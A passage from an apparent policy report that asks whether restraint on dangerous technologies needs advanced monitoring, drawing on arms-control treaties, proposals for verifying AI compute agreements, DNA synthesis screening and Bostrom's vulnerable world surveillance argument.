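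Premise (3) is therefore false as a general rule. Scientists kept to the Asilomar pause without special monitoring, countries phased out CFCs mostly through paperwork, and a nuclear attack on a city is obvious without sensitive instruments. The premise is still plausible for dangers where many people could defect and even one defection would be too many, because none of the five cases shows a norm or treaty holding under those conditions. Biology is moving towards those conditions as equipment gets cheaper. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which found that weapons programmes had been held back more by the difficulty of the biological research than by access to materials. He expects AI to make that research easier. If it does, restraint will have to cover many more people than the few specialists who can do such work today.

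## Whether agreements between states need advanced monitoring

The governments that sign an arms treaty are few and known, so nobody has to watch thousands of possible defectors. But a government may be far more tempted to cheat than a foam manufacturer was under the Montreal Protocol, because a state that secretly keeps a weapon its rivals have given up might be able to win a war with it. Arms treaties are therefore a hard test for the institutional route, and a good test of whether premise (3), that restraint works only with monitoring that needs advanced technology, is true of states.

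### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If the probability of getting caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It stops paying once

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. A treaty can therefore deter cheating even if its inspectors would miss most violations.

Slow weapons programmes are easier to deter than fast ones, because inspectors get more chances to find them. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering a programme that takes five years, their overall chance is about 23 per cent, which is just enough to deter it in this example. If the programme takes only one year, their overall chance is 5 per cent, which is far too low.

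The threshold also depends on how often other governments punish the violators they catch. If they punish only a quarter of them and let the rest keep what they gained, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 per cent. If they punish fewer than one in five, even sensors that detect every violation will not deter anyone. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute, says Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute is a long-standing critic of arms control, but several of the cases below fit its complaint.

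The calculation assumes that leaders judge the odds correctly. A leader who thinks the chance of detection is 5 per cent when it is 25 per cent may cheat anyway. For a weapon that could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty would need a chance of detection well above the threshold.

### When inspection is itself a danger

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states usually don't agree to arms control, even when inspectors could detect cheating, because inspections can also reveal military vulnerabilities. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

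In their model, one state may try to arm while the other watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and W is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

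The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is its expected gain, minus the cost of trying. Take S = 10, W = 40 and k = 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring must detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, monitoring must detect about 63 per cent. So a state that can arm twice as fast has to accept much closer monitoring.

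This sets a minimum level of openness, and the monitored state's need for security sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Where inspections expose nothing of military value, there is no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible with less than perfect monitoring.

In the 1990s, Iraq could not show inspectors enough to prove it had disarmed without putting Saddam Hussein at risk. Inspectors needed to see his presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, as investigators later found, it had no such weapons left. Coe and Vaynman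 conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security there would have been no war in 2003. The evidence can't establish that, because American leaders might have wanted to remove Saddam anyway. But inspectors in Iraq had enough instruments, and more advanced ones would not have made it safe for him to let them in.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the biggest warships for over a decade without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper reports were enough to reveal any large violation. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

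The naval treaties are a counterexample to premise (3), since monitoring them took no new technology and little that was advanced even for the time. But few modern weapons are as conspicuous as a battleship.

### How technology widens or closes the gap

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether a weapon resembles a battleship in this respect depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish the military form of the technology from the civilian form, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. If outsiders cannot distinguish the two forms, they need closer inspection. The more widely the technology is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

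Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is used. Military uranium enrichment is hard to tell from civilian enrichment because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear work takes place at a few isolated sites, so states have been willing to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Satellites, drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and the only agreement they found covering such technologies was the Biological Weapons Convention.

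Technological progress can make a weapon harder to limit by agreement. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident they could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and American officials could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

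Technological progress can also make it possible to limit a weapon by treaty, though researchers disagree about how this happened with long-range missiles. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed a limit, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the missiles were more important. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so analysts could not tell them apart in photographs. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres.

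SALT I depended on satellites on either account, so it supports the existing-capability version of the dependence claim. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it also supports the comparative version, because a then-new monitoring technology made the agreement possible.

The dead zone is a useful warning, but it contains only five of the technologies, and the classification relies on the researchers' own judgement. States may also have had little interest in limiting some of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics matters, but set it aside to isolate the effect of technology.

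### Nuclear test bans

The 1963 test ban shows how the limits of monitoring can shape a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had shaken leaders on both sides and, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, first prompted them to pursue nuclear arms control. The treaty covered only tests above ground and under water, most of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An explosion in the air, for instance, released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away.

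Underground tests were harder to detect because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three and suspected that the Americans wanted more so they could spy. The two sides left underground tests out of the agreement and continued them for almost three decades.

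Better seismometers might have closed that gap, so the episode somewhat supports the view that agreements can depend on technology that does not yet exist. But weapons laboratories on both sides also wanted to keep testing, and the difference between three inspections and seven was small enough that negotiators could have bridged it with existing instruments, as Wiesner and York believed at the time.

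The improved instruments came later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its monitoring network is designed to have 321 stations, 170 of which record ground vibrations. The others detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. In October 2006, when the network was still incomplete, more than 20 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the test.

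A state might still hide a very small test, or muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity. But an inexperienced country would learn little from a very small test, so G is small as well. The network can make cheating unattractive without detecting every test.

Even so, the treaty has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and by 2024 nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, had either never ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued that the country could not verify compliance and might need to test its ageing weapons. The monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. Yet between 1999 and 2024 North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion, so the norm against testing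 has worked fairly well without legal force.

The comprehensive test ban is therefore good evidence for the existing-capability version, since nobody could detect a small underground test from abroad without a sophisticated network. That network already exists and the remaining obstacle is political, so the ban is also evidence against the new-capability version.

### Missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were carried on trucks, which made them hard to track by satellite, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would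 have let Soviet inspectors into secret American factories.

From 1986, American negotiators reduced their demands and proposed permanent inspection at a single missile factory. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to both changes.

As many as 30 American inspectors then lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched its gates day and night, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. They measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Votkinsk also produced a permitted missile, the SS-25, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as identical on the outside to the banned SS-20. With an X-ray machine at the gate, inspectors could tell the two apart without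 seeing the details of the SS-25's design. The machine began operating only in 1990, almost two years after the inspectors arrived.

The X-ray machine reduced the conflict between transparency and security because it gave inspectors the one fact they needed and little else. But X-ray imaging was nearly a century old, and engineers only had to adapt it. People with tape measures did much of the work, after politicians had decided how much each side needed to know. The INF Treaty therefore supports at most the existing-capability version of the claim.

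The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. American intelligence had found the violation without any inspectors in Russia, but for years the United States could not make Russia give the missile up. The penalty, L, was too low, and better detection would not have raised it.

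New START, signed in 2010, ended for similar reasons. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged thousands of notifications about the movement of their weapons. They disagreed about details, but the system gave both sides a reliable count.

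The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the two governments extended the treaty unconditionally for five years in 2021, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons it did not cover. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections, and it suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty allowed no second extension and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

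Russia refused to admit inspectors because of a war and its wider quarrel with the United States. The monitoring equipment still worked, and better instruments would not have changed Russia's decision. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more generally that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

Someone who thinks technology was the obstacle could reply that New START was easy to monitor only because it counted large missiles and bombers. A successor that also covered short-range weapons and stored warheads would be much harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead without learning how it was built. Laboratories have tested equipment for this, but no treaty has used it. New tools could therefore make a more ambitious treaty possible,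 as the comparative version predicts, but they were not needed to keep the treaty that expired.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union, a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, exploited the treaty's lack of verification. Soon after signing in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became a major part of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued for years about whether to believe them.

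American satellites had photographed suspicious buildings, but the photographs could not show what was growing inside. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, provided the decisive information when he defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts who visited several sites in 1991 saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for civilian research. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

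Most of Iraq's biological weapons programme also came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute, as Coe and Vaynman recount. In both countries people revealed what remote instruments had missed. That is encouraging for the institutional route, but a treaty can't rely on chance events such as a family dispute. Detection also came late in the Soviet case, since Pasechnik defected some 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. The penalty was small too, as the British and American governments at first raised his information with Moscow in private to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev.

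Some governments and researchers now hope AI can do better. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Zakaria and Naik's plan from the same year also relies partly on AI. A program could compare national declarations with other records much faster than officials can and flag, for example, a laboratory that buys far more growth medium than its published research requires.

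False alarms would limit what such a system could do alone. Suppose it checks 10,000 laboratories, one of which is making weapons, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Even if it always finds the guilty laboratory, its list will also contain about 100 innocent ones. Inspectors could visit every laboratory on this much shorter list within a year, but the Convention gives them no right to visit any.

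Biology is nevertheless the strongest of these cases for the claim that agreements need new technology. A weapons laboratory can be small, its equipment has ordinary uses, and companies have trade secrets to protect, so existing methods may never have a high chance of detecting one. However, governments have not tried routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and no AI system has shown that it can find a hidden programme. The evidence supports the comparative version of the claim but does not prove the new-capability version.

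### What could verify an agreement on AI today

Proposals to limit AI raise the same questions, though no treaty exists yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Vaynman and Volpe expected verification of military AI to fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and will be in use almost everywhere. They suggested that states limit how they use AI instead of what they build, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

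More recent studies are less pessimistic because they concentrate on chips. Companies train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how these chips are used. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

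The monitoring methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Most of the technical methods would take years of research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

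| Method | What it could show | When it could be ready | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Work that a state has not declared | Now, though nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Now, if states admit inspectors | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Now, where companies cooperate | Ansari |
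| Limits on data passing between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one large system together | After minor changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | That a chip is doing the work its owner declared | One design could be built and tested in under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | How many calculations a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread | Ansari |

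If work on built-in meters started in October 2026, they would come into wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the method depends on chip production staying concentrated in a few places. He also thinks the meters only need to show tampering reliably, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than be impossible to break.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions by comparing types of agreement. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would combine simple checking devices in every data centre with a separate data centre that all parties trust, where computers could examine each side's records without revealing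 them. Even after those five years, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify.

### How much access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many AI agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon, while Harack and colleagues think rules on data centres cannot yet be verified. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and point out that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work in the data centres that need checking.

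Monitoring a data centre raises the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who can read all the code in the data centre needs few special instruments but could steal everything in it. A sealed device that reports only whether the chips have followed the rules would protect the owner's secrets, but engineers still have to develop one that both sides trust. The new technology would mainly reduce how much each side has to reveal. Existing tools may be enough if rivals are willing to reveal a lot, but otherwise an agreement may have to wait for the technology.

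Small errors would also matter more than they do for missiles. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips can account for 95 per cent of their working time over a month. The missing 5 per cent equals 500 chips running all month. A hundred such data centres would leave the equivalent of 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and Scher and Thiergart expect companies to become increasingly able to train one system across many sites.

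Power use and other outward signs might reveal what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise it. Researchers have started to work on this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in an advanced Nvidia chip, including some where training was hidden inside other declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a data centre, but so far it is only a schematic design.

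Whistle-blowers might reveal violations that instruments miss. If each of 100 people who know about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and kept its secret for about 15 years, so a state that frightens its citizens can make each person's chance of reporting much lower than 1 per cent. Whistle-blowing is a better safeguard in open societies, and a treaty that relied on it would restrain those societies more than their rivals.

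If better methods let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, monitoring chips would not be enough, and a lasting halt might have to cover research too. Research is much easier to hide than a data centre, because a small team may be able to do it with modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, from search warrants and whistle-blowers to reviews of the code used in training. Some are not ready, and Scher expects that some may prove undesirable.

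Verification can also succeed without making anyone safer. Inspectors may confirm that a company stayed under a limit on computing power, but Baker and colleagues note that somebody still has to work out whether such a limit prevents the harm. Missile inspectors had an objective standard to measure against, whereas no equally accepted test can yet show in advance that an AI system will be harmless.

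AI agreements therefore support the new-capability version more than the nuclear treaties do, but only for strict rules between rivals who refuse to open their data centres. For looser rules, or between governments willing to admit inspectors, monitoring could start with existing methods and new ones would improve it, as in the comparative version.

### Tools for pacing AI and evaluators inside companies

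"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, calls for tools to pace AI development. The request fits the comparative version well, because having the tools ready would make it easier for governments or companies to slow down, though it would not persuade them to do so.

A largely institutional alternative is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they can watch staff train and test new systems and ask them questions. This needs contracts, legal protection and skilled people, but no new chips. Evaluators would test the systems with software, most of which companies already have. They could also notice things that a meter on a chip would not detect, such as managers overruling a safety team or staff quietly dropping a test.

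Embedded evaluators resemble the inspectors who lived at the gates of Votkinsk, except that they would work inside the building. That makes them more useful but also harder for a rival state to accept. An American company might admit evaluators from an independent American organisation but would be much less willing to admit Chinese evaluators. A Chinese company would have the same objection to American ones.

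A neutral organisation could supply the evaluators, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the organisation to keep their secrets and report violations honestly, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gave governments good reason to doubt that. Evaluators could also inspect only the companies that let them in. Finding hidden data centres would still require intelligence agencies, satellites and informants.

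## Preventing attacks by individuals: surveillance and control of materials

Even if every government kept its treaties, a private person might still make a weapon at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if such a weapon could kill millions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

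Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

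According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or something equally bad, such as a very deep and long economic collapse.

The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a serious crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

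He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Strong global governance |
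| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Strong global governance, usually without closer surveillance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses it |

Surveillance of individuals is mainly a response to Type 1 vulnerabilities, which depend on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same five people could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions.

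### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom finds gentler remedies for Type 1 vulnerabilities inadequate. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Persuasion helps only a little, and he suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by just 5 or 10 per cent.

That figure is low because we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the residual from 2,000 people to 1,000 saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between those two figures, and the chance of that is about 8 per cent.

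Bostrom concludes that states would need to intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. As an illustration, he describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design that let a guard see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and people and machines check the officers for abuse. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse the system.

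He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. He does not say that the system would cost this little now. Machines would have to do almost all of the watching. Even if all the equipment were free, $140 would pay for only ten of the year's 8,760 hours of human attention per person, at $14 an hour.

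Bostrom also worries that a state would need many years to build such a system, while a blogger might explain how to make a new weapon only days before someone used it. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on for its own purposes.

### How many people could attack

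The case for watching everyone depends on how many people could carry out an attack. Let N be the number of capable people, a the chance that each of them tries in a given year, s the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody stops it, and d the share of attempts that the authorities intercept. The expected number of catastrophes per year is then

N × a × s × (1 − d).

If a million people are capable of causing a catastrophe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and a tenth of attempts succeed, there will be an average of 0.1 catastrophes a year. The table shows how this rate changes if the authorities intercept 99 per cent of attempts, or if only a thousand people are capable.

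| Capable people | Attempts intercepted | Catastrophes per year | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | None | 0.1 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% |

In this example, reducing the number of capable people from a million to a thousand is ten times as effective as intercepting 99 per cent of attempts, and it removes the need to watch the other 999,000. These inputs are only illustrative. Bostrom uses "one in a million" for a different quantity, the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that the share is higher than that, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

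Both methods would probably work less well than the table suggests. The attackers who evade surveillance are likely to be the most competent. If half of them succeeded instead of a tenth, the annual risk with 99 per cent interception would rise from 0.001 to 0.005.

The thousand people who keep their access might also be more dangerous than average. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory working on anthrax defences, though he died before any trial. If each of the thousand were ten times as likely to attack as the average capable person, the annual risk would be 0.001, the same as with 99 per cent interception. But a thousand specialists are few enough for employers to vet and supervise, and Bostrom recommends background checks and closer monitoring in some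 laboratories.

### Scarce materials

Nuclear weapons are the best example of how controlling a material can replace watching everyone. Nielsen recounts that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor believed someone who already had plutonium could make a crude weapon quite simply. The Soviet and British bomb programmes suggest it is harder than that. Either way, an attacker must first get plutonium or enriched uranium, and making it takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. States can therefore guard the material, count it and let inspectors check the records. No non-state group is believed to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

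These controls are imperfect. In 1994, police in Prague seized nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium from smugglers. But the controls have operated for decades using guards, accounts, seals and radiation detectors, all of which exist today. This record is evidence against the new-capability version of the dependence claim, at least for nuclear attacks by individuals.

New technology could weaken controls on materials, so a society might be safer with less technology in this area. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the material for them is hard to make, not because of the energy they release. Nielsen calculates that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. Bostrom warns that using lasers to enrich uranium could make the material easier to produce, and he would discourage research on the technique.

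Synthetic DNA is a newer and weaker bottleneck. Many laboratories order DNA from companies, which can check each order and refuse to make a dangerous sequence. Bostrom would like a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, so that fewer people own machines that make it.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screened perfectly and attackers chose among all suppliers at random. In the example with a million capable people, the risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 catastrophes a year, which gives an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. That is a large improvement, but far from enough on its own. An attacker who knew which companies did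 not screen would order from them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary until recently. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, screen orders with approved software and report suspicious ones. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job the software has not authorised, apart from limited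 offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

The policy does not cover people who pay for DNA with private money. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require gene synthesis companies to screen for all customers, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. Unscreened DNA could still come from other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty.

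Some gaps would remain even if every supplier complied. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, quotes experts who note that the policy leaves out machines already in use and that people can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. Gammack adds that AI could help someone design a harmful sequence that resembles no known threat. The basic checks use existing technology, which supports the existing-capability version, but the software will have to improve as design tools do.

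If an attack needs no scarce material, as with Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear weapon made from a battery, metal and glass, the authorities have no material to control and must watch people instead.

### Surveillance without computers

East Germany shows how far a state can take surveillance done mostly by people. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimated that it also had about 189,000 informants, while Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk put the number nearer 110,000. The Stasi also tapped telephones and opened letters, but people had to do most of the listening and reading.

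Even this force failed to stop some determined individuals. In July 1979 a family tried to fly to West Germany in a home-made hot-air balloon and landed just short of the border. The Stasi found the balloon and began looking for its makers, but the family and their friends bought cloth in small amounts from many shops, sewed a bigger balloon and escaped in September. In March 1980 Josef Kneifel, a metalworker, set off a home-made bomb at a Soviet war memorial. The Stasi took about five months to catch him, which would have been too late to stop a virus from spreading.

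Stopping people from leaving was one of the state's highest priorities, so the number who escaped shows roughly how well it could intercept people. Between 1961 and 1989, about 40,000 people got across the fortified borders, and courts jailed about 75,000 for trying to leave. If these figures cover most attempts, the authorities stopped about two-thirds of them. With the same success rate against a million potential attackers, there would still be an average of 0.033 catastrophes a year, and a 72 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years.

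Informants are more useful against groups than against individuals. On the higher estimate, about one East German in 87 was an informant, so a random group of 50 would have had a 44 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of five only a 6 per cent chance. In practice the Stasi did better because it placed informants in groups it suspected. But someone who works alone and tells nobody gives an informant very little to report. Human surveillance is therefore best suited to weapons that need a large organisation, which states can usually also control through materials.

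Human watchers alone could not monitor everyone. Watching one person around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so watching eight billion would take about 34 billion. Software could greatly reduce the number needed. If it raised one false alarm per person per year, and an officer needed ten minutes to check each alarm, about half a million officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all. Nobody has shown that software could be this accurate and still catch 99 per cent of real attackers. But watching a thousand specialists around the clock would take only about 4,200 people and no new software.

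Premise (3), that restraint works only with monitoring that needs advanced technology, is therefore strongest where very many people could attack alone using common materials. Intercepting nearly all attacks would then be impossible without machines that interpret what people are doing. Where a scarce material or a rare skill keeps the number of capable people low, guards, records and vetting can provide most of the protection.

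### The danger from the watchers

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests, for instance, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. A government that had to prevent every dangerous invention would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want powerful weapons and AI for itself.

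Tabarrok also argues that a government able to prevent a disaster may not be willing to do so. Many states could easily stop subsidising fossil fuels but do not. A world government would face the same lobbying and would have no rival government to expose its failures.

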